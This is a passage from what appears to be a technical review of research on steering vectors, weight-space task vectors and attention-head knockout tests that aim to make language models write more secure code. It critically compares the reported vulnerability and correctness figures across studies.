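| No decay over tokens | 14.2% | 69.6% |

Letting the probes decide when to steer improved both scores. The decay cost a little security but saved a lot of working code. (The paper's text credits the decay with improving security, which its own table contradicts.)

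Steering at the last layer worked best here too, so these corrections may also work mainly by making particular tokens more or less likely, though the probes limit when the corrections are applied. Yu and colleagues compared layers by their effect on the generated code and don't mention using separate tasks for tuning, so the reported gains may be somewhat too high.

They compared their method with only one trained alternative, SVEN, and did not compare it with a security prompt. SVEN, which shares its name with the data set, learns a short sequence of vectors to place before the prompt. With SVEN, the 7B model had a vulnerability rate of 35.0%, which is worse than with no intervention, so outperforming SVEN is only weak evidence for their method.

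Corrections computed for Qwen2.5-Coder had mixed effects on Qwen2.5-Instruct, a general model with the same structure. They lowered the vulnerability rate of the 3B version from 24.7% to 22.0%, but raised that of the 14B version from 36.4% to 41.8%. Corrections computed for one model therefore can't be relied on to work on a related one.

### One direction for all languages and flaws

In their method, SCS-Code, Wendlinger and colleagues use the same steering vector in every case. It is the direction they had extracted from the model's choices between secure and insecure snippets. They computed it from only 50 pairs of Python snippets because more pairs hardly changed it.

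To choose the layer without using the test tasks, they added the vector to one layer at a time and counted how often the model switched its choice between the two snippets. In Llama-3.1-8B, this had a strong effect only at layers 13 to 15. In the generation experiments, they steered one layer per model, usually layer 12 or 13, and added the vector at its original length to every token, including those in the prompt.

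The main benchmark was CodeGuard+, a set of 91 tasks in Python and C/C++ that covers 34 types of flaw and includes functional tests. A program counted as vulnerable if either CodeQL or SonarQube, a similar tool, flagged it. The table gives each figure before and after steering. The vulnerability rate covers only distinct programs that compile.

| Model | Vulnerability rate | Working | Working and secure |
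|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 37.4% → 37.2% | 52.9% → 53.1% | 33.0% → 34.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.8% → 33.5% | 75.9% → 78.8% | 49.7% → 52.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.5% → 35.2% | 73.2% → 76.5% | 44.2% → 48.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 36.2% → 29.3% | 80.3% → 84.4% | 52.8% → 60.3% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 30.8% → 28.0% | 68.1% → 65.7% | 42.1% → 48.2% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 38.7% → 35.9% | 73.0% → 72.9% | 45.5% → 46.4% |

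The joint pass rate rose for all six models, but not always because the code became safer. For Llama-3.1-8B, the security rate among working programs rose only from 61.5% to 61.9%, well within the margin of error, and most of the gain in the joint pass rate came from more programs working. This model's activations had clearly separated secure from insecure choices at layer 15, so a direction that is easy to detect can apparently do little for security when added back to the activations.

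Llama-3.1-8B is also the only model on which the team tried random vectors. The security vector gave a joint pass rate of 52.9%, while five random vectors of the same length averaged 49.0%, about the same as no steering. So the vector's direction matters, even though little of its effect on this model was on security. Perhaps the secure snippets in the training pairs were also better written, which would make the vector point partly towards careful code in general.

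Steering never fixed some flaws. On the log injection tasks, steered Llama-3.1-8B wrote nearly ten working programs per task, and none was secure. Almost every model that Santos de Moura and colleagues tested produced this flaw in every language. Either the model has no tendency to write safe logging code that the vector could bring out, or the vector doesn't cover this flaw.

At three times the normal steering strength, Llama-3.1-8B's vulnerability rate fell to 32.6%, but fewer programs worked, and the joint pass rate dropped below its unsteered level. The vector also affected ordinary text at this strength. When asked how to plan an event, the model advised choosing a location that was safe and complied with local regulations. This is only one example, but it suggests that the direction isn't purely about code.

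The team tested other languages with CWEval, the five-language task set from Sternfeld and colleagues' typo experiment. CWEval checks security by running each program. The Python vector raised the joint pass rate of four models by 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points, from starting rates of 14% to 19%. Among working programs, 53% to 60% were insecure before steering and 48% to 55% after it, as calculated from the joint pass rate and the share of programs that worked. These figures are averages over the five languages, so the vector may work much better in some than in others.

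Wendlinger and colleagues also compared steering with adding a code comment that stressed security. For Llama-3.1-8B on CodeGuard+, the comment lowered the vulnerability rate more than steering did, to 29.3%. But only 66.6% of the programs worked, and the joint pass rate fell to 46.2%. StarCoder2 often followed the comment with only more comments, which contain no vulnerabilities.

This isn't a fair test of prompting, because the models were given code to continue and no instruction to write it securely. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, adding one sentence to the prompt nearly doubled the joint pass rate of GPT-5.6 Sol, a far more capable model. Even the comment looked better than steering when the models had ten attempts per task. On CWEval, CodeLlama produced at least one working and secure program for 51.0% of tasks with the comment and 41.7% with steering.

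The fine-tuned rival was SafeCoder, which trains a model on secure and vulnerable examples. It lowered CodeLlama's vulnerability rate on CodeGuard+ to 20.2%, but only 35.0% of its programs worked, and its joint pass rate of 25.5% was far below the 48.2% from steering. On Mistral, SafeCoder and steering were about equal, at 49.0% and 48.7%. (The paper's comparison table gives 42.2% for steering, but that row seems to be a copy of CodeLlama's unsteered results.)

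Constrained decoding, which forces the program to include certain safe keywords and avoid unsafe ones, did better than steering. It gave Llama-3.1-8B a joint pass rate of 59.2% and DeepSeek-Coder 62.4%, compared with 52.9% and 60.3% for steering. But someone has to write the keyword lists by hand. Combining the two methods raised the rates slightly further, to 61.6% and 63.5%.

### A shared direction for cryptographic code

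*Many Repairs, One Direction* (Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues, October 2026) studied whether different types of flaw have anything in common inside a model, which fifty mixed pairs can't show. It used far more data on a narrower subject, the misuse of cryptographic libraries. Typical mistakes are hashing data with the outdated SHA-1 function, writing an encryption key directly into the source code, and deriving a key from a password with 100 rounds of computation instead of 100,000.

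The team covered ten types of misuse in Java, TypeScript, C# and Python. For each of the 40 combinations, five GPT models together wrote 300 programs. GPT-5.6 Sol then rewrote each of these 12,000 programs into pairs of secure and insecure versions that differed only in the relevant choice. It made one pair for each of four code structures, such as putting the key in a named variable or directly in the call, for a total of 48,000 pairs.

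Both versions in a pair are new rewrites, so the direction can't just separate older code from newer code, as it might if the pairs came from real security fixes. But language models wrote all of the code, so the results may not carry over to code written by people.

For each pair, the team averaged the activations over the body of each program and subtracted:

repair vector = mean(h | secure version) − mean(h | insecure version)

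They then averaged the vectors from the four structures, which left 12,000 repair vectors for each of five models with 7 to 16 billion parameters. To choose a layer, they trained probes on all but one type of misuse or all but one language, then tested them on the one left out. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best layer was layer 14.

The repairs grouped by type of misuse much more than by language. The average cosine similarity was 0.61 to 0.69 between repairs of the same type in different languages, and 0.10 to 0.13 between repairs of different types in the same language. The researchers also matched the average repair for each combination of type and language to the nearest type, using only the other three languages as references, and got 38 to 40 of the 40 right. The model therefore represents a change from SHA-1 to SHA-256 similarly in Java and Python, but quite differently from a change from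 a fixed key to a random one.

Cosines of 0.10 to 0.13 seem low enough to justify a separate vector for each type, but they also indicate a small common part, since cosines between unrelated directions in a space this large would average close to zero. CrypSteer, the team's steering method, is designed to isolate that common part.

A plain average wouldn't isolate it well, because the repair vectors have very different lengths. Among the 40 combinations, the longest average repair was 14 to 23 times as long as the shortest. Suppose two repairs are (20, 0) and (0, 1). Their average, (10, 0.5), has a cosine similarity of 0.999 with the long repair and 0.05 with the short one, so steering with it would be almost the same as steering with the long repair alone. If the researcher first divides each vector by its length, the two become (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their average, (0.5, 0.5), has a cosine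 similarity of 0.71 with both.

CrypSteer therefore scales every repair vector to length 1. It then looks for the direction v, also of length 1, along which the scaled repairs u_i are most extended:

v₁ = the v that maximises (1/N) · Σ (u_i·v)²

This is the first principal component. Each later component maximises the same quantity while staying perpendicular to the earlier ones. Ordinary PCA first subtracts the average repair, but CrypSteer skips this step because it would remove the common part that the method is meant to find.

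Squaring gives a repair that points backwards along v as much weight as one that points forwards. For example, the repairs (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6) have an average square of 0.64 along the horizontal axis and 0.36 along the vertical axis, so the horizontal axis is the first component. But steering along it would help with one repair and undo the other, while both repairs point the same way along the vertical axis. CrypSteer therefore checks the first ten components in both directions and picks the one along which the most types of misuse have a positive average. This was the second component for Qwen2.5 and the first for the other four models.

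A program's position along the resulting direction is roughly a tally of its secure choices. In each language, the team took a program with ten cryptographic operations and made all 1,024 combinations of secure and insecure choices. They predicted each version's position by adding up the effects of repairing each operation on its own. The predictions were mostly very accurate, with a median R² of 0.97, where 1 is perfect.

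When the team computed the direction from 70% of the programs, the repairs in the remaining 30% had an average cosine of 0.32 to 0.34 with it. This alone is weak evidence of a common concept, because the average of ten perpendicular directions has a cosine of 1/√10, or about 0.32, with each of them, even though they share nothing. The steering results are better evidence of a common concept.

### How well the shared direction steers

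Lu and colleagues wrote 200 new prompts, five for each combination of language and type, and generated 30 programs per prompt. They added the direction at the last prompt token and every new token. The strength was one σ, a measure of how widely the activations of the 96,000 programs spread around their average.

Their checker labels a program secure if it follows the rule for the relevant type of misuse. The "valid" column shows the share of programs that parse or compile, import the right libraries and make the required calls with suitable arguments. This is a weaker standard than functional correctness. Nobody ran tests, so a valid program could still return the wrong result.

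| Model | Not labelled secure | Valid | Secure and valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.9% → 22.9% | 72.7% → 69.5% | 47.5% → 57.2% |
| CodeGemma 7B | 53.7% → 43.3% | 37.9% → 39.3% | 21.3% → 26.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.8% → 33.0% | 74.7% → 72.0% | 44.8% → 50.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 35.8% → 30.5% | 73.8% → 72.2% | 50.6% → 52.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 38.1% → 31.3% | 89.1% → 86.9% | 55.8% → 60.9% |

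Steering raised the share of secure programs by between 5.28 and 15.00 percentage points. The increase in programs that were both secure and valid was smaller, between 2.32 and 9.67 points, because steering also made slightly more programs invalid in four of the five models.

Lu and colleagues then removed each type of misuse from the data in turn, computed the direction from the other nine, and used it to steer the model on the missing type. Security still improved by 3.87 to 13.20 points. When they also left out the target language, the gains were 4.47 to 13.42 points. Most of the effect doesn't depend on having examples of the specific flaw. This is good evidence that these repairs have something in common inside the model.

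But the ten types are closely related. For four of them, the repair replaces a value written into the code, such as a fixed key, a fixed salt or a hardcoded password, with one from a safer source. If Lu and colleagues leave out fixed salts, the direction can still capture nearly the same repair from fixed keys. Leaving out all four at once would be a harder and more informative test. They also haven't tested whether the direction helps with flaws outside cryptography, such as SQL injection or a missing bounds check.

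The shared direction did slightly better than a separate direction for each of the 40 combinations, averaged from that combination's own 300 repairs. It produced more programs that were both secure and valid in all five models, and more secure programs in four. Lu and colleagues suggest that a specific average also picks up details of the surrounding code, which cancel out when many different repairs are averaged. This is plausible, but they tested other strengths only for the shared direction, and the specific directions might have done better at a different strength.

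Much of CrypSteer's advantage over a plain average comes from scaling the vector for each repair to the same length. Averaging the scaled vectors raised the share of secure programs by 0.9 to 3.9 points compared with averaging the raw ones. Using a principal component instead of the average of the scaled vectors changed the share by −1.0 to +2.2 points, so most users could skip that step.

The team did not use the 200 prompts from the main results to choose the layer, but they did use them to compare steering strengths. They tried only three strengths, and doubling the strength reduced the share of secure and valid programs in four models, so any bias from this choice is probably small.

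CrypSteer also produced more secure code than two other kinds of steering vector, SCS-Code's, which is built from choices between snippets, and Surgical Repair's, which is built by contrasting instructions to write secure and insecure code. But on Llama-3.1-8B, SCS-Code's vector gave more programs that were both secure and valid (58.5%, against 57.2% for CrypSteer). The team tested all three methods at the same strength and at the layer chosen for CrypSteer. They didn't compare any of them with a security prompt or with fine-tuning.

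Subtracting a security direction generally makes a model's code less secure, so anyone who can steer an open model towards safety can also weaken it. Reversal also helps check whether the direction itself causes the effect, because a random disturbance wouldn't be expected to have opposite effects when added and subtracted. CrypSteer passed this check in all five models. SCS-Code passed it clearly in four of six, but not in Llama 2 or Llama 3.1. In Yu and colleagues' 7B model, two of the four kinds of correction lowered the vulnerability rate even when reversed. They had added the reversed corrections for all nine types together, without the probes, and suspect that these partly cancelled out. Even so, some of that model's improvement may come from the disturbance rather than the direction.

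### Changing the weights instead

Wang, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors*, apply similar arithmetic to the model's weights, the numbers that training sets and that normally stay fixed afterwards. A task vector is the difference between a model's weights after and before fine-tuning. Their method, SecVecCoder, fine-tunes one copy of the model to prefer secure code and another to prefer vulnerable code, using 803 pairs from SVEN. It then combines them:

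W = W_base + (W_secure − W_base) − θ·(W_vulnerable − W_base)

If one weight is 2.0 in the original model, 2.3 in the secure copy and 1.9 in the vulnerable copy, then with θ = 1.5 the new weight is 2.0 + 0.3 + 0.15 = 2.45. After this one change, the model needs no extra step for each token.

The two copies have to differ mainly in how secure their code is, as contrastive pairs do. With ordinary fine-tuning, their task vectors pointed in similar directions, with cosines of 0.33 to 0.77, probably because both copies mainly learned to write code like the training data. Subtracting one from the other therefore removes useful coding ability along with the insecure patterns. Wang and colleagues got better results by focusing training on the tokens where the secure and vulnerable versions differ, which lowered the cosines to between −0.73 and 0.03.

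On 17 CodeGuard+ tasks, steering reduced the vulnerability rate of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, as measured by CodeQL, from 22.9% to 1.2%. The share of working programs rose from 81.2% to 97.2%, and the joint pass rate rose from 60.0% to 96.0%. Across six models, the joint pass rate rose by 2.1 to 36.0 percentage points.

Yu and colleagues steered the same model with vectors from the same data set, against the same nine types of flaw, and also used CodeQL. Without steering, their vulnerability rate was almost the same, at 23.2%, but their best correction lowered it only to 14.3%. That gap is large enough to take seriously, although the test tasks weren't exactly the same and nobody has run the two methods side by side.

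The weight-space figures are probably too optimistic. Wang and colleagues chose θ = 1.5 because it gave the best average on the same 17 tasks they report. Each task is worth almost six points, and generating 100 programs per task adds little when the settings make those programs very similar. The results on 12 further tasks, which cover four types of flaw absent from the training data, are more convincing because they didn't influence the choice of θ. On those tasks, the joint pass rate of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B rose from 36.7% to 75.8%, and the gains across all six models ranged from 2.0 to 39.1 points.

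Wang and colleagues' results also suggest that the steering studies underestimate fine-tuning. On Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, SafeCoder lowered the vulnerability rate to 3.8%, and 78.4% of its programs still worked, a far smaller loss of functionality than Wendlinger and colleagues found with CodeLlama. SVEN lowered the vulnerability rate to 19.2%, whereas it had raised the rate in Yu and colleagues' experiment. On DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, SafeCoder had a higher joint pass rate than SecVecCoder (79.3% versus 68.2%).

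Changing the weights currently looks more promising than adding a vector to the activations for making generated code safer. But changing the weights is less useful for studying failure modes, because fine-tuning can teach the model things it couldn't do before. An activation vector leaves the weights unchanged, so if adding one turns an insecure program into a working, secure one, the original model could already write the secure version but usually didn't. That is some evidence about why it failed.

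## Knockout tests of which components cause insecure code

Researchers can knock out a model's components one at a time to study which ones lead it to write insecure code. Steering doesn't identify those components.

Yan and Yao ran knockout tests on attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The heads where a probe could best detect a flaw were no more influential than the others they tested. Steering at the influential heads almost eliminated two types of flaw but did not clearly improve security on the other three. Most of the evidence suggests that the cause of insecure code lies in layers before the final one, though a rival account places it in the final layer. None of these studies ran the experiment that would settle the question.

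### Pairs written by the model itself

The data set, CodeSec-Pairs, consists of Python programs generated by Llama. For each task, the model generated ten programs from an ordinary prompt and ten from a prompt that asked for a vulnerability, and CodeQL labelled each one as safe or vulnerable. This gave 9,342 pairs covering five types of flaw: path traversal, cross-site scripting, code injection (running a user's text as code), skipped certificate checks (connecting to a server without verifying its identity) and unsafe deserialization.

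The team trained the probes and derived the steering vectors from the 4,260 pairs in which both programs came from the ordinary prompt. They used the other 5,082 pairs only in the knockout tests. Each of those pairs matches a safe program from the ordinary prompt with a vulnerable one that the model wrote on request.

As in CrypSteer's pairs, neither program is simply an older version of the other, but the two often differ in much more than security. Depending on the vulnerability type, GPT-4.1 classified only 6% to 9% of the pairs as single small edits and 22% to 50% as substantial rewrites. In one path traversal pair, the vulnerable program appends product reviews to a text file, while the safe one stores them in a database. An average over such pairs could partly reflect a tendency to use databases.

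Probes on whole layers reached 71% to 87% accuracy on validation pairs. The best layer was between 9 and 11 for four of the types and the last layer, 32, for certificate checks. The accuracies are probably a little high because the team kept the version of each probe that scored best on those same pairs.

Probes on 960 of the 1,024 single heads reached at least 65% accuracy for certificate checks, but none did for path traversal, even though the layer probes worked. The information about path traversal must therefore be spread over several heads or come from the MLPs.

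### How the knockout score works

The knockout test doesn't require the model to write anything. The researchers feed it the two finished programs of a pair and record how probable it finds each token:

score(program) = (1/T) · Σ log P(token t | prompt, earlier tokens)

preference = score(safe program) − score(vulnerable program)

Here T is the number of tokens in the program. They then set one head's output to zero at every token of the program, compute the preference again, and average the change over the validation pairs:

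effect of the head = preference without the head − preference with it

Suppose the safe program scores −0.40 per token and the vulnerable one −0.50, so the preference for safe code is 0.10. Zeroing one head changes the scores to −0.45 and −0.47, which reduces the preference to 0.02. The head's effect is 0.02 − 0.10 = −0.08. Since removing the head reduced the preference for safe code, the head normally promotes safe code. A positive effect would mean that it promotes vulnerable code.

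These small per-token preferences add up over a program. If the safe and vulnerable programs are both 100 tokens long, a preference of 0.10 makes the safe one about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as likely as the vulnerable one, while a preference of 0.02 makes it only about 7 (e²) times as likely.

The score covers every token, including those that have nothing to do with the flaw. In the product review example, a head that favours database code would appear to promote security. When a pair comes from two different prompts, the test scores both programs after the ordinary prompt, even though the model wrote the vulnerable one for the other prompt. A head that merely keeps code consistent with its prompt could therefore also appear to promote security.

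### Readable heads are not the influential ones

For each type of flaw, Yan and Yao knocked out the 256 heads with the most accurate probes. The rank correlation between a head's probe accuracy and the effect of knocking it out was between −0.072 and +0.023, where 0 means no relation and ±1 a perfect one. With 256 heads, the margin of error is about ±0.12, so any true correlation within this group is at most weak.

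The most influential of the 256 heads ranked between 64th and 249th by probe accuracy, depending on the type of flaw. Examining only the 50 heads with the highest probe accuracy would have missed it for every type of flaw. Probe accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which heads to investigate or change, at least among heads that already rank fairly high.

The correlation uses signed effects, so it can miss a relation between a head's readability and the size of its effect. If the most readable heads had effects of +0.08 and −0.08 and the least readable had +0.01 and −0.01, readability would predict effect size perfectly, but the signed correlation would be about zero. This is less likely because the most influential heads rank low in readability, but correlating readability with absolute effect size would be a better test.

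The team also never knocked out the other 768 heads. This matters most for path traversal, where no single head was very readable, so the choice of 256 was close to arbitrary. The heads that matter for it could easily be among the other 768.

Setting a head's output to zero can also do more damage than removing the information it carries, because many heads add a roughly constant amount to the residual stream that later layers rely on. For this reason, *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs* (2026), which looks for the components that control programming-language syntax, replaces each component's output with its average. The paper also repeats its whole analysis with 12 and then with 40 components, and finds that the number of components affects how localised a behaviour looks.

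Knocking out one head at a time misses heads that can substitute for each other. If either of two heads can make the model add a check, removing one changes little, so both appear unimportant. Yan and Yao acknowledge that they didn't measure such interactions, and don't claim to have found the full mechanism.

### Security against correctness

The knockout results also helped the team choose where to steer. Steering with the difference in means lowered the vulnerability rate on new tasks by an average of 20.8 percentage points at the heads with the strongest safety-promoting effects, compared with 13.0 points at the best layer for probing and 8.8 points at the heads with the best probes.

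More than half of the gap between the two ways of choosing heads comes from cross-site scripting, where the rate fell from 54.9% to 17.6% with the heads chosen by knockout but only to 52.9% with those chosen by probe. For deserialization, the rates were 19.6% and 23.5% respectively, a difference of two programs out of 51.

Steering at the influential heads often reduced functional correctness. For code injection, it lowered the vulnerability rate from 51.0% to 33.3%, but the share of correct programs also fell, from 25.5% to 9.8%. These heads evidently affect more than security, and steering them strongly enough to change security can disrupt their other functions.

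Other ways to make code safer can also make it work less often. *DeepGuard* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested SafeCoder, the fine-tuning method, on Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. The model's security rate rose from 78.0% to 87.0%, but its share of working programs fell from 91.0% to 63.9%. The joint pass rate fell from 69.6% to 52.7%.

Security and correctness don't always conflict. When Yan and Yao steered a whole layer against unsafe deserialization, the vulnerability rate fell by 25.5 points and the share of correct programs rose by 11.8 points.

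### DuoSteer

To reduce the trade-off, Yan and Yao add a second vector that pushes towards correct code. They call the method DuoSteer, and it works as follows:

1. Rank the heads by their effect on the preference for safe over vulnerable code, and take the top 32 or 64.
2. Collect about 400 pairs per type of flaw in which both programs are safe but only one is correct. Because both are safe, their difference in means should reflect correctness alone.
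3. Rank the heads again, this time by their effect on the preference for correct code, and take the top ones.
4. While the model writes, add the safety vector at the first set of heads and the correctness vector at the second.

For a head with output z, the change is

z ← z + α_s · v_safe/σ + α_c · v_correct/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the head's output, and each term applies only if the head is in that set. The two strengths can differ. For cross-site scripting, for example, they are 2 and 3.

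A single vector from vulnerable, incorrect programs to safe, correct ones did much worse. It lowered the vulnerability rate for cross-site scripting only to 49.0%, and the model produced empty or broken output for all five types at strengths above 3. With one vector, researchers can't choose separate strengths or locations for security and correctness.

The two sets of heads overlap more than Yan and Yao suggest when they describe them as largely disjoint. For deserialization, 25 of 64 heads were in both sets, while two random choices of 64 heads from the same 256 would share about 16. The vectors are more clearly distinct, with average cosines between −0.16 and +0.08 across all heads.

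The table shows Llama's results before and after DuoSteer, on 70 tasks for path traversal and 51 for each of the other vulnerability types. CodeQL judged security and GPT-4.1 judged correctness. The joint score is the share of correct programs multiplied by the share that CodeQL did not flag.

| Type of flaw | Vulnerability rate | Correct | Joint score | Joint score, settings chosen on held-out pairs |
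|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 32.9% → 30.0% | 72.9% → 61.4% | 48.9% → 43.0% | 42.0% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 54.9% → 3.9% | 90.2% → 82.3% | 40.7% → 79.1% | 75.9% |
| Code injection (CWE-94) | 51.0% → 37.2% | 25.5% → 27.5% | 12.5% → 17.2% | 13.4% |
| Certificate checks (CWE-295) | 5.9% → 7.8% | 41.2% → 60.8% | 38.8% → 56.0% | 49.8% |
| Deserialization (CWE-502) | 64.7% → 0.0% | 58.8% → 94.1% | 20.8% → 94.1% | 94.1% |

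For deserialization, CodeQL flagged 33 of the 51 unsteered programs and none of those steered with DuoSteer. Steering also increased the number of correct programs. For path traversal, DuoSteer reduced the number of flagged programs only from 23 to 21, and fewer programs were correct.

The training pairs may explain this difference. In 71% of the deserialization pairs, the safe program replaces a dangerous call with a safer one, often in nearly the same way. In 64% of the path traversal pairs, GPT-4.1 found no dominant kind of fix. Averaging the changes gives a clear direction only when they are similar. With only five types of flaw, though, this explanation is hard to test, and the untested heads could also account for the failure.

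### How reliable the gains are

In the table, the vulnerability rate falls by an average of 26.1 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives 26.9, which is the average you get if you count the 1.9-point increase for certificate checks as a decrease.

A larger concern is that the team chose the number of heads and the steering strengths separately for each type of flaw, using the same tasks on which they report the main results. They acknowledge this and also report a fairer test, choosing the settings on 100 held-out pairs per type. The average gain in the joint score then fell from 25.5 to 22.7 points. The two large gains barely changed, but the gain for code injection nearly disappeared.

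The gains also depend on how the model picks its tokens. In the main results, it always picks the most probable one. With ordinary random sampling, the joint score for deserialization rose from 9.7% to 39.6%, a large improvement but still far below the 94.1% in the main results. The gain for cross-site scripting held up much better, with the vulnerability rate falling from 66.7% to 7.8%.

The joint score multiplies the share of programs that were correct by the share that CodeQL did not flag, which assumes that safe programs are correct as often as vulnerable ones. It can therefore differ from the joint pass rate that some other studies report, which counts the programs that are both correct and safe. For code injection, 14 of the 51 steered programs were correct and 32 were not flagged. The joint score corresponds to about nine programs that were both, but the true number could be anything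 from 0 to 14. It would be low if most of the correct programs relied on a dangerous function to work. For deserialization, CodeQL flagged nothing, so the two measures are equal.

CodeQL labelled both the training pairs and the test programs, and it misses many flaws that people find. The vector could therefore steer the model partly towards vulnerabilities that CodeQL doesn't recognise. Running attacks against the programs would test this. The team did run the available unit tests for three vulnerability types to check correctness. The pass rate rose from 62.7% to 88.2% for deserialization and fell from 86.3% to 78.4% for cross-site scripting, which roughly agrees with GPT-4.1.

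On Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, the joint score rose for all five types, by 4.7 to 20.1 points, but only the gain for cross-site scripting was clearly larger than chance would explain.

### A prompt reduces flaws almost as much

Yan and Yao compared DuoSteer with a proper security prompt, which most steering studies don't do. The prompt listed mistakes to avoid for the type of flaw in question. It lowered Llama's vulnerability rate by an average of 25.0 percentage points, almost as much as DuoSteer did. But correctness fell by an average of 17.6 points with the prompt, while it rose by 7.5 with DuoSteer.

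This downside of prompting may not apply to other models. Huang and colleagues tried a simple safety instruction on two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder. The joint pass rate fell from 69.6% to 62.3% for the 3B model, but rose from 61.9% to 70.2% for the 7B model.

Yan and Yao also fine-tuned Llama on 5,000 of its own safe and correct programs. This made cross-site scripting and certificate flaws more common, and the share of correct programs for code injection fell to 2.0%. Their fine-tuning is a weaker baseline than methods such as SafeCoder because it did not include vulnerable examples for contrast.

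The team then examined cases in which the prompt had turned a vulnerable program into a safe one. At the most influential head for each type of flaw, they compared the prompt's effect on the head's output with the safety vector. The absolute cosine similarity was below 0.02, so the two were almost perpendicular. When Llama writes safer code because it was asked to, this head's output apparently doesn't move along the safety vector. Steering may therefore produce safe code through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use, although one head per type of flaw is weak evidence.

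### Models that explain a flaw and still write it

*Surgical Repair of Insecure Code Generation in LLMs* (Sandoval et al., 2026) offers a more specific theory, that models write insecure code despite having the relevant security knowledge. The same model that writes a vulnerability can identify and explain it when asked, a mismatch the paper calls the Format-Reliability Gap.

According to the study, the gap arises in the final layer. Information about security is present from the earliest layers but has no effect until the final one, where the demand for well-formatted output outweighs it. In tests on five models from three families, covering six types of vulnerability, steering vectors for each type reduced insecure code by 74% in the best case.

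Other studies support the claim about behaviour, with some reservations. *Broken by Default* (2026) used a theorem prover to prove flaws in 89 programs, then asked the model that wrote each program to review it. The models called 70 (78.7%) vulnerable. But all 89 were vulnerable, so a model that labelled every program vulnerable would have scored 100%. The false-alarm rate matters a great deal here, because models often give the same answer for both the vulnerable and the fixed version of a function.

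*SoK* (2026), a survey of secure code generation, compares models' scores on questions about secure coding with how often their code both works and is secure. Knowledge scores were higher across 18 combinations of model and method. But the two scores measure different things, and code that doesn't work also lowers the second.

A model could be better at spotting insecure code than at avoiding it simply because the two tasks provide different information. When it reviews code, its input includes the whole program and a question about security. When it writes code, it has to anticipate the flaw before the code exists, often from a prompt that doesn't mention security. The gap could therefore arise even if no internal security signal is being overridden by competing signals.

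The surrounding code also affects whether models write secure code. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) placed coding agents in real C and C++ projects with either secure or insecure existing code. The agents produced secure solutions 25 to 49 percentage points less often when the existing code was insecure, and the gap grew to 39 to 55 points when the researchers asked them to follow the project's conventions. This failure depends on what the model copies from its context, which is hard to attribute to formatting alone. *Repairing LLM Executions for Secure Automatic Programming* (2026) instead assumes that models store knowledge that leads to vulnerable code, and intervenes when a model starts to use it.

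### Middle layers or the final layer?

Successful steering in the middle layers seems to contradict the final-layer theory. Wendlinger and colleagues usually steer at layer 12 or 13, and CrypSteer uses layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B. Yan and Yao steered layers 9 and 10 of the instruction-tuned version of that model and lowered the vulnerability rate for two types of flaw.

But this doesn't refute the claim, because a vector added at layer 13 stays in the residual stream up to layer 32 unless something cancels it. The layers in between might not use it, and the final layer alone might produce the effect.

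Other results fit the theory less well. In the experiment by Wendlinger and colleagues on choosing between two snippets, only layers 13 to 15 had a strong effect. If the vector merely travelled to the final layer, adding it at layer 25 should have worked about as well as adding it at layer 13. Yan and Yao also found influential heads scattered over many layers, although they did not knock out any MLPs, including the one in the final layer.

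The middle layers also seem to matter when a model checks code for flaws. In *Dissecting the Black Box* (2026), replacing layer 10's output with its average cut the share of vulnerable programs the model detected to 19.3%, while it still labelled 96.9% of safe programs as safe. Part of this may be a general shift towards answering "safe". Even so, the layer clearly affects the answer, so the model does use security information there when asked about security. That information could still play a different role when the model writes code.

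Using probes, Huang and colleagues found that the security signal in Seed-Coder-8B was easiest to read in the middle to upper layers and weakened towards the end. This fits the idea that other information outweighs security information late in the model, but suggests that the loss happens gradually over several layers.

Some evidence does favour late layers. The forum study *a steering vector for sql injection vulnerabilities in phi 1* found that layers 21 to 23 of Phi-1.5 contributed most to the tokens that indicate SQL injection. But it measured each layer's direct contribution to the next token, which tends to favour late layers because earlier layers affect the output mainly through later ones. Yu and colleagues also got their best results at the last layer.

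*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) shows that information can look inactive until the late layers even when a model is working normally. Billa used the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to an intermediate activation to see which token it would predict. In four models, including Llama-3.1-8B, the answers to simple prompts such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," didn't appear until the last 20% to 30% of the layers. In the smallest model, Gemma-2-2B, a trained probe was over 93% accurate at every layer, yet steering the early layers had no effect.

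It is therefore normal for readable information to have no visible effect until late layers, and this alone isn't evidence that formatting has suppressed anything. The best layer for steering also depends on the concept. Billa could change an answer from London to Paris at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B but not at layer 13, while another small model had a clear direction for refusing requests in its middle layer.

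The best layer to steer may depend on the flaw. A flaw that involves one token might respond best to late steering, while one that requires a check across several lines might need earlier steering. Certificate checks fit this idea, since the fix is sometimes just to delete "verify=False" and the last layer was the best one to probe. CrypSteer's success at layer 14 doesn't fit, because many of its repairs change a single algorithm name or number.

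A better experiment would add the security vector at layer 13 and subtract it just before the final layer. Suppose an activation's position along the security direction is −1, and steering adds 3, raising it to 2. If layers 14 to 31 don't use the change, subtracting 3 returns the position to −1, the final layer receives its usual input, and the code stays as insecure as before. If those layers do use the change, for example to prepare an input check, they will have written new information along other directions. The subtraction doesn't remove that information, so the code should still improve.

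The final-layer theory also predicts that, where safe and unsafe code diverge, an unsteered model should favour the safe token just before the final layer and the unsafe one just after it. Researchers could check this with a version of the logit lens that corrects for differences between layers. They would also need to measure how often the final layer reverses choices unrelated to security. If it reverses those just as often, the reversals would do little to explain why code is insecure.

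## Steering experiments on types, correctness and library choice

Researchers have also tried using steering vectors for goals unrelated to security, such as correcting wrong type annotations, making more programs pass their tests, and changing which language or library a model picks. Steering often works well for types and library choice. Results for correctness conflict. One workshop paper reports clear gains from a single direction, but in two other studies, steering towards correct code slightly reduced the number of working programs.

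### Finding type errors by renaming

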